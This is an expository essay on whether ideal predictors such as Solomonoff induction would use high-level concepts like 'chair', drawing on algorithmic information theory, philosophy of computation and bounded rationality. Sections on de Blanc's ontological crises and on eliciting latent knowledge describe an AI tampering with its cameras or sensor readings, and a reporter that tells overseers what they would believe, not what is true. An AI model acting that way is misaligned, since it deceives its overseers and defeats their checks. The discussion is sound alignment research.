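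In ordinary physics, specifying the location takes few bits. Hutter lists all the stars that have ever existed in order of age, and needs about 75 bits to identify the Sun. Another three bits pick out the Earth from the eight planets, and 33 pick out one person from seven billion. The total is 111 bits, which would delay the point at which the physics program overtakes the object program by less than eight minutes.

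But this address uses the concepts of star, planet and human being, and a program that contains only physics would have to define them. Hutter mentions coordinates as an alternative. It takes a little over 400 bits to give a position in the observable universe to within a thousandth of a millimetre and a time to within a billionth of a second. The definitions of star, planet and human being would therefore have to fit into about 300 bits to make the program shorter than one that uses coordinates. That might be enough for "star", but hardly for "human being", so the program would be shorter with coordinates.

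Using coordinates also causes problems. If history depends on chance, very few histories have a camera at any particular place, so the program would have a large loss on the first frames. It might do better to search each history for something like a camera, if it can describe one briefly. The Earth also moves about 30 kilometres a second round the Sun, so the program can't keep reading from one fixed point. It has to follow the same piece of wire over time, so it needs a rule for what counts as the same piece. Even a program built on pure physics may therefore need a macroscopic concept of the thing that records the picture, but this doesn't show that it needs a concept of the chairs in the picture.

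Hutter assumes that the camera is in an objective world. *Law without law* (2017) drops that assumption. It starts from an observer's state and a single postulate, that Solomonoff induction correctly predicts what the observer will see next. On that approach, neither atoms nor chairs are assumed at the start, and each belongs in the model only if it helps predict the stream of observations.

### The choice of machine

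The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. A universal computer could have a short instruction that means "draw a chair here", which might shrink the object program to a few hundred bits. Another could have the equations of physics built in, which might shrink the physics program to about the same length.

The usual answer is the *invariance theorem*. If *U* and *V* are universal computers, then

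*K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + C*,

where *K_U(x)* is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* on *U*. The constant *C* is the length of a program that makes *U* imitate *V*, and it is the same for every *x*. For the camera, this means that a change of machine can move the date on which physics takes over, but can't prevent it as long as the object program keeps losing. Giving the object program another 10,000 bits of advantage would keep it ahead for another 11 hours.

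But the constant can be arbitrarily large. In *Solomonoff Induction*, a philosopher's review of what the method achieves, Sterkenburg (2026) stresses that for any particular sequence, the description lengths on two machines can differ by any amount, depending on the machines chosen. If one fixes the two machines first, the difference per bit approaches zero as the sequence grows, but this is little help in deciding whether chairs belong in the best model of 11 hours of video.

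More data never helps decide between two programs that give exactly the same probabilities to every possible recording, even if only one of them has a component for chairs. Every frame changes their weights by the same factor, so the ratio between the weights stays at the value the machine gave it at the start.

### Whether chairs shorten the initial conditions

So far, physics has not needed the concept of a chair, because the laws and the starting state already generate everything. A 2025 argument against this view is that high-level structure makes the starting state itself shorter to describe.

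The argument begins with repetition. If two parts of the world share information, describing each separately means giving the shared part twice. In terms of *H*, the average number of bits needed for a description, and *I*, the shared information,

*H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − I(X; Y)*.

A high-level description states once what many atoms have in common, and corrections then supply the details. For example, "a chair is moving to the left" describes motion shared by trillions of trillions of atoms. If the high-level history also follows simple laws of its own, as in chemistry or economics, the whole description becomes even shorter.

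The obvious objection is that simple laws and a simple starting state would generate all this anyway, chairs included. The reply is that the starting state may not be simple. As with the colliding gas molecules, predicting further ahead in a chaotic world takes more digits of it, and Bédard and Bergeron (2022), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, give a general formula. To know the state to *k* bits after *j* steps, one needs about

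*k + λj*

bits of the starting state, where *λ* measures how chaotic the system is. In the toy world whose digits move one place to the left every second, *λ* is 1. Someone who recorded only the leading digit each second would gain nothing from knowing the law, because the recording would simply be a list of the starting digits. Someone who recorded eight digits each second would gain a lot, because most of each reading repeats the one before.

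The next step in the argument is that describing later structure is a short way to specify the extra digits that a longer history needs. For a chair to exist in this room tonight, a great many details of the distant past had to be right. Mentioning the chair therefore gives a lot of information about those details, perhaps more than it takes to mention the chair.

Reporting a chair doesn't save any bits in an efficient code if chairs are only as common as the laws and a random start imply. Suppose that, given everything described so far, one in 1,000 of the possible starting states leads to a chair at a certain spot. Learning that the chair is there narrows down the starting state by about 10 bits, but reporting an event with a probability of one in 1,000 also takes about 10 bits. The report would save bits if chairs turned up at half of such spots, because it would then take one bit and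 still provide 10. That would require chairs to be far more common than the laws and a random start imply.

Such savings are rare. There are so few short programs that fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Chaos makes the description of the starting state long, but a long random string is no easier to compress than a short one.

One version of the argument runs the laws backwards. If the universe is tidier today than it was at some earlier moment, one could describe today's state and compute the earlier one from it. With reversible laws and a state of finitely many bits, each state can be computed from the other, given the laws and the time between them. The time since the Big Bang, counted in the smallest units physicists consider meaningful, takes about 200 bits to write down, so the two states have almost the same description length, however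 different they look. A short description of one moment is also enough for the whole history, so chairs at other moments add nothing to the description length.

The argument would succeed if the starting state had structure that the physics program left out. A low-entropy start would not be enough, because it is easy to add to the program, which would then explain the formation of stars and planets without further additions. I know of no evidence for other structure that physics would miss but a concept like "chair" would capture.

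### Separating regularity from noise

A program that reproduces a recording exactly has to include the noise of the sensor as well as the chairs. To ask whether "chair" belongs to the regular part, one needs to divide the description in two. A *two-part code* does this by first describing a set *S* of recordings that share certain regularities, and then saying which member of the set is the actual recording *x*. The total length is

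*K(S) + log₂|S|*,

where *K(S)* is the description length of the set and *|S|* is the number of recordings in it.

At one extreme, *S* contains every recording of the right length. This takes almost no bits to describe, but it captures no regularity, and all the work falls to the second part. At the other extreme, *S* contains only *x*, so the first part has to describe all the noise. Andrey Kolmogorov's *structure function* covers everything in between:

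*h(α) = the smallest value of log₂|S|, among sets that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α*.

It tells us how much remains unexplained if the model may use only *α* bits.

One extra bit of model can always record one bit of noise, which halves the set and lowers *h* by one, so the total length stays the same. When an extra bit lowers *h* by much more than one, the model describes a regularity. Bédard and Bergeron call such a point a drop, and propose that a recording shows *emergence* when its structure function has several drops. The simplest model that gives the shortest total contains all the regularity, and whatever remains is noise.

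Their example is a simulated gas of particles moving on a grid. A short model gives the rules, the size of the grid, the number of particles and the running time, and leaves the starting positions to the second part as if they were noise. But the positions came from a random-number generator, which is itself a short program, so a longer model can include it and produce another drop. That leaves the number someone typed in to start the generator. If that number is long enough, a still longer model might capture the programmer's tendency to press some keys more than others.

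We can apply this to the camera, using the lengths and losses in the table and a recording of three million frames, or about 33 hours. Moving from the program that repeats the last frame to the object program adds 5,000 bits to the model and removes 2,970,000 from the second part, so the total drops by about 2,965,000 bits. Moving on to physics adds another 10,000 bits to the model and removes another 30,000 from the second part, so the total drops by about 20,000 more. Physics gives the shortest total, but tracking objects accounts for more than 99 per cent of the saving over repeating the last frame.

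This result is better for chairs than the contest between programs suggests, because a concept can be missing from the best model and still be part of the regularity in the data at an intermediate level. Bédard and Bergeron also prove that the model at each drop can be computed from the recording with very little extra information, roughly as many bits as it takes to write down the recording's length. In that sense, the object model is a property of the recording and needn't reflect the habits of whoever studies it. The choice of machine still has some influence, though, and no program can compute the structure function in general.

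But it isn't clear that the object model would contain the concept of a *chair*. If the room has only one chair, its shape is just a long list of numbers. Moving those numbers from the model to the second part leaves the total length unchanged, so the simplest model would leave the shape to the second part, along with the starting positions of the gas. The regularity left in the model would be that some rigid thing persists in that place.

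With more chairs to describe, a general template for chairs can shorten the total description. Suppose that describing a piece of furniture from scratch takes 3,000 bits, the template takes 4,000, and describing a chair with the template takes only 1,000. Each chair then saves 2,000 bits, so two chairs make up for the length of the template, and the total is shorter from the third chair on. Footage from a camera in a furniture shop would justify the concept within minutes. To justify including beanbags, the footage would also have to show people sitting down.

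### What "universal" guarantees

In the 2014 thread, the critic argued that nobody could dismiss "chair" as a hack if it appeared in Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg's review makes this claim harder to defend by showing how much depends on choices the theory leaves open.

If a model has weight *w* in the mixture and gives the data probability *P(x)*, then the mixture gives the data a probability *M(x)* of at least *w × P(x)*. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss can exceed the model's by at most log₂(1/*w*) bits. For a model with a weight of 2⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰, the difference is at most 6,000 bits. This bound holds for any data, whereas the bound on squared error assumes that a computable process generates the data. Sterkenburg thinks it is hard to judge whether nature meets that condition.

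The method also can't be carried out. Sterkenburg traces the reason to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of 50 per cent or less. A computer can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns it. Similarly, a person could wait for a prediction about whether they will sit in a chair and then do the opposite. A predictor that eventually learns every computable sequence must therefore be uncomputable, as the Solomonoff mixture is. One can approximate its predictions but never be sure how close the approximation is.

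People who treat Solomonoff induction as an ideal often say that practical systems can approximate it. Sterkenburg replies that for *any* computable prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and a limit on computation that make the method count as an approximation. This is true whether or not the method uses the concept of a chair, so finding that concept in a working system is no evidence that the ideal would contain it.

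Sterkenburg is also sceptical about the role of simplicity. The mixture is reliable because it gives some weight to every model in a very large class, and many other ways of assigning weights would do this too. The proof does not depend on the preference for short programs. This matters for the camera because the claim that chairs come first rests entirely on the initial weights, unlike the claim that a program which keeps predicting worse than others must eventually lose its influence.

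The convergence guarantees are about the probabilities of the next bits. They hold whether most of the weight is on programs that have a component for chairs or on programs that don't, so even a complete proof that the predictions converge would not settle the critic's question.

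## When a model has a concept it does not name

A complete simulation of a room with chairs would store the position and velocity of every atom and use the base-level laws to compute the room's state one second later. None of its variables would stand for a chair. Yet anyone who plotted the positions would see the chairs, and the simulation would correctly predict whether each one would hold the next person who sat down. Whether the simulation has the concept of a chair depends on what having a concept requires.

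### Four criteria

The strictest criterion is that the concept must be explicit, meaning that the model has a distinct variable for it. A program that tracks objects has a variable for chairs, but the simulation doesn't, because its variables stand for atoms. The variable's name doesn't matter, since a programmer could change it to "q7" without affecting what the program does.

A distinct variable can be useful even to a model that already predicts perfectly. In *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (2019), Ried, Eva and colleagues gave simple learning agents 27 objects that differed in mass, size and electric charge. The agents saw only a number for each object and had to predict the results of six experiments, two for each property. An agent can get everything right by memorising all 162 results, but it can also work out that hitting an object and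 putting it on a scale reveal the same hidden property. When a new object arrives, the agent that memorises has to try all six experiments, while an agent with three variables can try one for each property and infer the other results. Agents that had formed such variables did noticeably better at applying old knowledge to new experiences. The room simulation is in a better position than the agent that memorises, though, because the laws of physics already apply to new objects.

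A looser criterion is that a short program can find the chairs in the model's state. It might look for solid bodies with a raised surface at about knee height that could bear a person's weight. The program would perhaps take 50,000 bits, which is tiny compared with the 4 × 10²⁸ bits that record the atoms of one chair, so the simulation meets this criterion. Achille and Soatto (2022), in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, call a program like this a discriminator if it always stops and correctly answers yes or no. They distinguish it from a generator, which eventually lists every instance of a concept. Testing every possible input in turn with a discriminator gives a generator, but some concepts have a generator and no discriminator. For example, a program can list all the programs that eventually stop by running more and more of them for longer and longer, but Turing proved that no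 discriminator for them exists.

The short program contains most of the information about chairs, not the simulation. Someone could replace that program with one that finds heaps of laundry, or objects whose weight in grams is a prime number, and the simulation would meet the criterion just as easily. By this criterion, the simulation has every concept that anyone can briefly define in terms of atoms, including many that nobody has ever used.

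We can also require that changing the relevant part of the model changes its predictions about chairs. The simulation passes this test too, because if we move the chair's atoms one metre to the left just as a simulated visitor is sitting down, the visitor lands on the floor. A system that stored a photograph of the chair in a file it never opened would fail, even though a short program could find the chair in the photograph.

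A final test is whether the system can answer new questions about chairs, such as whether this one would hold a person who weighs 120 kilograms. The simulation's only inputs and outputs are positions and velocities, so it can't accept the question as it stands. An engineer could add the atoms of a person of that weight to the seat, run the simulation and see whether the legs break. The simulation can answer almost any question about the chair this way, but only with an engineer's help.

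A system might answer any number of questions correctly and still have a slightly different concept from the one people have. Achille and Soatto give the example of photographs labelled "kitchen", which might equally well illustrate "indoors", "furniture" or "white stuff". Similarly, a system might agree with people about a thousand chairs and then disagree about a beanbag. Achille and Soatto conclude that an outside observer cannot in general know, after a finite time, that a system has understood a concept, even if it has.

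So the simulation has the concept of a chair implicitly, but only in the sense that somebody who already knows what chairs are can find them in it. It therefore matters how much of the work of identifying chairs this person is allowed to do.

### Rocks and walls

If we put no limit on the help we give in finding a concept in a system, almost anything has the concept of a chair. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same formal structure as the program. He thought a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

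Putnam had published a more detailed version in 1988, which we can apply to a chair. If we watch a rock for seven minutes, we can call its states in successive minutes *s₁* to *s₇*. The rock's surroundings affect it slightly all the time, so it is never in exactly the same state twice. Over the same seven minutes, a chair in the next room is upright except in the third minute, when it has tipped over, and the seventh, when it is broken. We can define "tipped over" as *s₃*, "broken" as *s₇* and "upright" as any of the other five states. Anyone with these definitions can then work out the chair's history from the rock's states.

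Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that the table covers only what happened. A system that really carries out a computation must also do the right thing in circumstances that never arise. If somebody had tipped the chair over in the fifth minute, the rock would still have been in *s₅*, which the table would wrongly match to "upright". The room simulation doesn't have this problem, because you can tip the simulated chair over at any time and watch what follows.

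But Chalmers also showed that this reply is not enough, because a clock and a dial can easily be added to the rock. The clock moves reliably from one state to the next, and the dial stays wherever somebody sets it. By his first definition, a rock with these two parts can carry out any computation that takes no input. For a computation that takes input, a record of all past inputs can replace the clock. A machine that always prints 0 would then count as testing whether numbers are prime and printing 0 in either case, if it had a dial and kept such a record.

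Chalmers's solution was to require that each part of the computation's state correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and that the regions affect one another as the computation requires. A fake can meet this condition only if every region records the state of all the others at every step. With three regions, the fake triples in size at each step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large as at the start. Chalmers concluded that no realistic system could be a fake of this kind, though he admitted that such fakes are logically possible and that his definition needs a further condition to exclude them.

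He also suspected that the demand for separate regions is too strict, because ordinary computers move data around in memory. Similarly, if a carpenter replaces the simulated chair's legs, different entries in the simulation's memory stand for the legs, but it is still the same chair.

Not everyone accepted Chalmers's reply to Putnam. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a computer running a particular program. Chalmers could accept this, since he had argued that going through the right sequence once is not enough to count as running the program. Brown, in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, objected that the kind of machine in Chalmers's definition is too powerful, because it can perform any computation in a single step.

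Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably avoid the conclusion that every wall runs every program. His deeper objection was that physics contains no computations until an observer interprets something as one. Chalmers answered that an observer can choose which description of a system to use, but not whether the description is true of it. This seems right for the chairs in the simulation. People can choose to look for chairs rather than objects of prime weight, but they can't decide how many they will find.

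### The cost of the decoder

Another way to exclude the rock is to measure the size of the *decoder*, meaning whatever reads the answer off it. For the rock, the decoder is the table, which needs a new entry every minute. With three possible entries, the table grows by about 1.6 bits a minute, or 16,000 bits a week. Writing down the chair's history without a rock takes the same number of bits, so the rock contributes nothing. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, a forum post, makes the same point with a list of consecutive whole numbers. The list can "implement" any computation if a table matches each number to a step, but only because the table already contains the steps.

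The program that finds chairs in the simulation is longer than a table covering only the first week. The table grows as it covers more time, so a program that stays at 50,000 bits becomes shorter than the table after a little over three weeks. The program also works for other rooms and for events that never happen.

We have to count a decoder's running time as well as its length. A short decoder could run the 16,000-bit physics program from the beginning of the universe, find the room and report on the chair without using the rock at all, but this would take an enormous amount of computation.

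*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) develops this idea with a waterfall that supposedly plays chess. To get a move from it, somebody would have to translate a chess position into a starting state of the water, then translate the final state back into a move. A program that could do this would almost certainly be working out the move by itself. The essay's conjecture is that for every chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good program that needs about as much time and memory but no waterfall.

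Complexity theorists faced a similar difficulty in defining the hardest problems that computers can solve quickly. They count a problem among the hardest if a limited program could use its answers to solve all the others. The program has to be limited because any fast program could solve the others without those answers, so every problem would qualify. One standard limit is to give the program so little working memory that it probably can't solve them alone. Similarly, a decoder should be too weak to do the job we want to credit to the model. The program that finds chairs meets this condition, because recognising a shape in a list of positions takes far less work than predicting where all the atoms will go.

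Nobody has settled how complex a decoder may be, and the question has come up again in research on neural networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a popular test of whether a network follows a particular procedure. Researchers replace part of the network's internal state with the value it would have had for a different input, then check whether the output changes as it would if the network followed the procedure. This requires a map that matches parts of the state to steps of the procedure. The paper proves that if any map is allowed, a network that solves a task passes the test for every procedure that solves that task. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer of the network loses information about the input.

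In their experiments, complicated maps perfectly matched a simple procedure for completing sentences to language models with random weights, which could not do the task. So the test can be trivial even though it involves changing the model's state and observing the effect. As one of the models learned, simpler maps became sufficient, which suggests that the map's complexity is informative. But the researchers found no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better match.

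### Goals that refer to chairs

If we only want the room simulation to predict what atoms will do, it doesn't matter whether its concept of a chair is explicit. But if somebody uses the simulation to plan, and gives the system the goal of keeping six chairs in the room, the system can't choose between plans until a decoder counts the chairs in each one. The simulation only shows where every atom would go. A bad decoder would give the system a different goal. If it counted anything with a flat top at knee height as a chair, the system could meet its target with cardboard boxes.

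A system can have the same trouble if it starts with an explicit concept and later gets a better model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers a system meant to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms, as in classical physics. If the system then switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer refers to anything in the model. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, using *ontology* for what this report calls a world model.

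He mentions that one could avoid the problem by defining goals in terms of what the system observes, since its sensors stay the same when the model changes. But the people who build such a system usually care about the room, not the sensor readings, and manipulating the readings might be easier for the system than changing the room.

He proposes translating the goal into the new model. Let *U* give a value to each state of the old model, and let *φ* map each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to probabilities over several of them. The value of a new state *y* is then *U(φ(y))*, or the probability-weighted average of *U* if *φ* gives probabilities. When the new model is more detailed, *φ* is a coarse-graining, so it serves as the decoder.

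To find *φ*, de Blanc looks for a way to make each model imitate the other. He also needs a map *ψ* in the opposite direction. Suppose the system takes some action, and write *T₀* and *T₁* for the laws by which the old and new models predict its result. One can translate a new state into an old one, apply the old law and translate back, and the result should be close to what the new law gives directly:

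*ψ(T₀(φ(y))) ≈ T₁(y)*.

This is much like the condition for an abstraction layer without errors, *S(f(x)) = f(T(x))*, but it allows probabilities and approximate matches. De Blanc also requires the same in the other direction, and that both models predict the same observations. For each mismatch, he measures how many extra bits a predictor would lose on average by using the translated probabilities when the model's own are correct. A program then adjusts the two maps step by step to make the total as small as it can.

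He tried this on a system that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The program started from random maps ten times, and the best result was almost exactly this:

| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model |
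|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The fifth cell therefore gets 1 and the others get 0, so the system goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

The same table gives a less obvious answer for other goals. Suppose the system's goal had been to stand in the third cell. In the new corridor, the third cell gets a value of about a half and the fourth gets 1, so the system would go to the fourth. That makes sense if its programmers meant "one step from the right end", but not if they meant "two steps from the left end". Both descriptions picked out the same cell in the old model, and comparing the two models can't show which description the programmers meant.

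De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. A chair recorded with 4 × 10²⁸ bits has 2 to the power of 4 × 10²⁸ possible states, and his method would need a table with a separate column of numbers for each. Any usable map from atoms to chairs has to be a program far shorter than that table.

### A decoder that reports what people would believe

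*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) also starts from the worry about manipulated readings. It describes an open problem that the Alignment Research Center was working on. Suppose people train a model to predict what cameras will show, then search for actions that lead to good-looking predictions. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras. For example, if the aim is to protect an antique chair from thieves, hanging a photograph of the chair in front of the lens would produce perfect footage.

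The model may well contain the information that the chair is gone, since predicting the footage required working out what the thieves and the photograph would do. The problem is to train a second program, the *reporter*, to read this information from the model's internal state and answer questions about it. People can train the reporter on simple cases where they know the right answers.

Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The *direct translator* finds the part of the model's state that concerns the chair and reports what it implies. The *human simulator* works out and reports what a person who watched the footage would believe. They give different answers only when the footage would fool people, and then people can't supply the right answers for training. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes both the model and a person's understanding as networks of variables linked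 by probabilities. It supposes that a direct translation between the two networks exists, because both reflect the same world, but leaves open how to find it. It also raises the concern that a search for just any mapping between them would find the human simulator.

Penalizing decoders for length and running time excluded the rock, but here it might select the wrong reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the model's state. But a reporter could use that state only as a source of random digits for choosing among the situations that fit the footage. Its answers would then vary with the state but give no more information about the chair than the footage does, and the reporter would still be simpler and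 faster than the direct translator.

In 2025 researchers still disagreed about how to penalise complexity in programs that read information from neural networks. Sutter and colleagues mention several earlier attempts, such as checking how much a decoder can memorise or measuring its description length, but in their view none settled the debate. Even an agreed penalty would not be enough to find the direct translator whenever the human simulator is simpler.

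### What the AI from Alpha Centauri would learn

In *What do rationalists think about the afterlife?*, the critic said that the alien AI would have the concept of a chair once the other AI had told it something about human history. Suppose it records in its databanks that humans used things called chairs. It now has a distinct variable for chairs, which the room simulation never had. But if nothing connects that record to arrangements of atoms, the AI can't find a chair in its own model or answer a question about an unfamiliar piece of furniture.

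To make that connection, the model needs a decoder. Its knowledge of physics would help, because it could simulate a human body and test which objects would support that body with its knees bent. The resulting concept would be closer to "seat" than to "chair", since it would include suitable tree stumps and exclude chairs with broken legs. The rest of the boundary of "chair" depends on how people used the word, and a finite list of examples leaves that open, as it does for kitchens.

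If the AI's model is detailed enough, it could simulate people and ask them about the difficult cases. People decide whether a beanbag counts as a chair, so it makes sense to ask them. The human simulator was the wrong reporter for the stolen chair because whether there is a chair behind the photograph doesn't depend on what people think, and they can easily be wrong about it. So the AI should let its simulated people walk round the object and sit on it before it asks them what to call it.

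If the AI already had a perfect record of every atom on Earth, the concept of a chair would only help it sort that record and understand anyone who mentions chairs. In the story all the humans are dead, so the other AI is the only one left to ask about chairs.

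## Whether layers of abstraction shrink or grow with resources

A perfect record of every atom is an extreme case, and most reasoners gain computing power gradually. In the 2014 thread, the reductionist expected reasoners to drop layers of abstraction as their computing power grew, while the critic expected them to add more. Both wrote as if abstraction were a single quantity, but at least four things could change.

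Programs that plan how to empty an office building can differ in four ways. The *number of concepts* may be five or 5,000. Their *fineness* may range from coarse, like "furniture", to fine, like "oak chair with a cracked back leg". The *number of layers* is low if a program plans directly in arm movements, and higher if it groups movements into trips, trips into rooms and rooms into floors. *Reliance* is how much a program needs its concepts, which may be for every prediction or only when it has no time to simulate the furniture in detail.

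These quantities can move in opposite directions. If the program replaces "furniture" with 200 kinds of furniture, it has more concepts and finer ones, but no more layers. If it gets a simulator that can predict whether a leg will snap, it relies less on the concept of a cracked chair, even if it keeps the concept for talking to people.

### Working from lower down

The reductionist had two reasons to expect fewer layers. Each layer can introduce errors, and a reasoner with more computing power can start from a lower level. Suppose the rules of each layer fail independently in 1 per cent of cases, and any failure spoils the final prediction. A prediction that passes through one layer is then right 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent for five layers and 90 per cent for ten.

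Extra computing power lets a reasoner simulate an object in finer detail, but the detail grows much more slowly than the power. An engineer who wants to know whether a chair will hold can divide the wood into small cubes and calculate the forces between neighbours. Halving the width of the cubes makes eight times as many of them. The time steps must also be half as long, because a vibration crosses a smaller cube sooner, so the work grows 16 times. A computer that is 1,000 times as powerful can therefore use cubes only 5.6 times narrower. Going from one-centimetre cubes to cubes about the width of an atom would take roughly 6 × 10³⁰ times as much computing power.

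This supports a version of the reductionist's claim. With more computation, a reasoner can use a finer lowest-level description, and so rely less on rules like "sound chairs hold people". But the description gets finer slowly, and a simulation with smaller cubes still has a layer of cubes between the atoms and the chair.

### The price of a bit

Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, investigated whether abstraction might result from limits on processing power. In their model, *w* is the state of the world, *a* is an action and *U(w, a)* is the utility of taking that action in that state. The reasoner has a rule *p(a|w)* that gives the probability of each action in each state. The best rule maximises

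*E[U(w, a)] − (1/β) × I(W; A)*.

The first term is the average utility. *I(W; A)* is the information that the action carries about the state. It is zero if the reasoner always does the same thing, and three bits if the reasoner has a different action for each of eight equally likely states, because it has to tell all eight apart. Each bit of information reduces the total by 1/*β*, so when *β* is large, processing information reduces it only slightly.

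The solution is

*p(a|w) = p(a) × exp(βU(w, a)) / Z(w)*,

where *p(a)* is how often the reasoner takes the action overall, and *Z(w)* makes the probabilities add up to one. When *β* is close to zero, the exponential is close to one for every action, so the reasoner behaves the same way in every state. When *β* is very large, the best action for each state swamps the others.

One of their examples is a shop that recommends another item based on what a customer has bought. The 13 possible purchases fall into four categories, such as fruit and computers, which fall into two super-categories, food and electrical goods. Recommending the item that goes best with the purchase, such as cream with strawberries, has a utility of 3. Recommending the best-seller of the right category has a utility of 2.2, and the best-seller of the right super-category 1.6.

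If customers buy all 13 items equally often and a recommendation from the wrong super-category is worth nothing, we can work out when each policy is best.

| What the shop recommends | Average utility | Bits needed | Best of the four when a bit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same best-seller to everyone | 0.9 | 0 | more than 0.74 |
| The best-seller of the super-category | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 to 0.74 |
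| The best-seller of the category | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.47 to 0.60 |
| The item that goes with the purchase | 3.0 | 3.7 | less than 0.47 |

The full model also allows mixtures of these policies. At *β* = 1.3, which sets a penalty of about 0.53 per bit of information processed, Genewein and colleagues found that the best rule recommends the category's best-seller for all but three of the purchases. As they lowered the penalty, the rule moved abruptly from one level of abstraction to the next.

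A tighter limit on processing therefore produces coarser responses, and relaxing it eliminates the coarse concepts, as the reductionist expected. A shop that has enough processing capacity to treat every purchase separately has no use for "fruit". But the number of different responses rises from one to 13, so the shop ends up with more concepts.

We can learn little from the model about the number of layers, because the shop makes only one decision at a time. *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints* (2017) extends the approach to sequences of decisions. Limits on processing also produce a hierarchy of abstractions there, and the reasoner then solves the problem at the level of detail that works best with the computation available.

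The first few bits usually add the most utility. In another example from the 2015 paper, someone can reach for a cup in four ways. One fails, one spills half the contents, and two work almost equally well. One bit is enough to rule out the two bad options and gives about 95 per cent of the maximum utility. A second bit adds the rest. If the reasoner tries options at random until one is good enough, each further bit doubles the minimum average number of tries. Two bits take at least four tries on average, and 20 bits take at least a million.

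### Differences that never matter

Extra processing power does not make every concept finer. Genewein and colleagues also simulated an animal that meets insects, rodents and big cats, each in three sizes. Insects of different sizes require different hunting techniques, but the rodents do not, and the animal should run from any of the cats. Even when the simulation penalised processing only lightly, the best perceptual system distinguished the insects by size but treated the three rodents as one category and the three cats as another. When the researchers made the penalty on processing for choosing an action ten times as large, the insects and rodents merged too, which left only "prey" and "predator".

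"Big cat" remains a useful concept here because telling the cats apart takes processing and brings no benefit. If the formula gave processing no weight, lumping the cats together and separating them would score equally, but any weight above zero makes lumping score higher. This supports the critic's view that efficiency matters however much processing power is available. The concept also depends on a purpose, since a vet treating the cats would need to distinguish them.

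Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, studies what a reasoner can discard without harming its decisions. In reinforcement learning, a reasoner learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Abel requires a good abstraction to still allow nearly optimal behaviour, be efficient for the reasoner to construct, and reduce the time needed for planning or learning.

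We can make the requirement about behaviour precise. Let *Q(s, a)* be the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and choosing the best actions afterwards. Suppose the reasoner merges two states only if, for every action, their values differ by at most *ε*. It then picks the action with the highest average value in the merged group. Each average is within *ε* of the true value, so the chosen action is at most 2*ε* worse than the best one. Over 100 decisions, the total loss is at most 200*ε*.

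For example, sitting down might be worth 10 on an oak chair and 9.8 on a pine one, and fetching another chair might be worth 7 in both cases. The reasoner can then merge oak and pine without harm, because sitting down is the best action either way. If the chair has a cracked leg and sitting on it is worth −50, that is about 60 less than sitting on a sound chair, so the reasoner has to keep the crack in its model. It can discard the paint, the species of tree and nearly everything about the atoms. If 30 yes-or-no details make no difference to any action, ignoring them turns about a billion states into one.

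Anyone who knows *Q* has already solved the problem. A grouping fails Abel's other requirements if it takes longer to find than it later saves, so it is useful mainly when the reasoner can reuse it for new tasks. Abel also lists limited data and limited perception as reasons for abstraction, and more computing power does not remove those limits.

### Plans with subgoals

The critic's prediction of more layers fits planning much better than single decisions. Suppose a robot has to fetch a chair from another floor, which takes 12 steps, with ten options at each step. There are 10¹² possible paths. If the robot knows three useful places to pass through on the way, such as the lift and the storeroom door, it can plan four stretches of three steps each and has to examine only 4 × 10³, or 4,000, paths.

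In general, with *b* options per step, a plan of *n* steps takes

*bⁿ* paths without subgoals, and *(n/k) × bᵏ* paths with a subgoal every *k* steps.

The more computing power a reasoner has, the more it loses by not using subgoals. If the robot had 1,000 times as much computing power, it could examine 10¹⁵ paths without subgoals, which would extend its plans from 12 steps to 15. With subgoals, it could plan 4,000 stretches instead of four, which would extend its plans to 12,000 steps.

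Richard Korf published an analysis of this kind in 1987. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* (1991) gave assumptions under which the size of the search falls from exponential to linear in the length of the solution, as in the formula above. Knoblock (1994) describes hierarchical planning as breaking a large problem into smaller subproblems, with more abstract versions of the problem leaving out some details.

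The subgoals still have to be chosen, and with ten candidates for each of 4,000 subgoals, there are far too many combinations to examine. The robot therefore needs subgoals for its subgoals. Suppose it has ten options for each step at every level, and each step at one level becomes three steps at the level below. Planning 27 steps then takes one search at the top level, three in the middle and nine at the bottom. Each search covers 1,000 paths, so the total is 13,000, compared with 10²⁷ without layers. Each further layer triples the length of the plan and roughly triples the work. So every time the robot's computing power triples, it can use one more layer, and a thousandfold increase gives it about six more.

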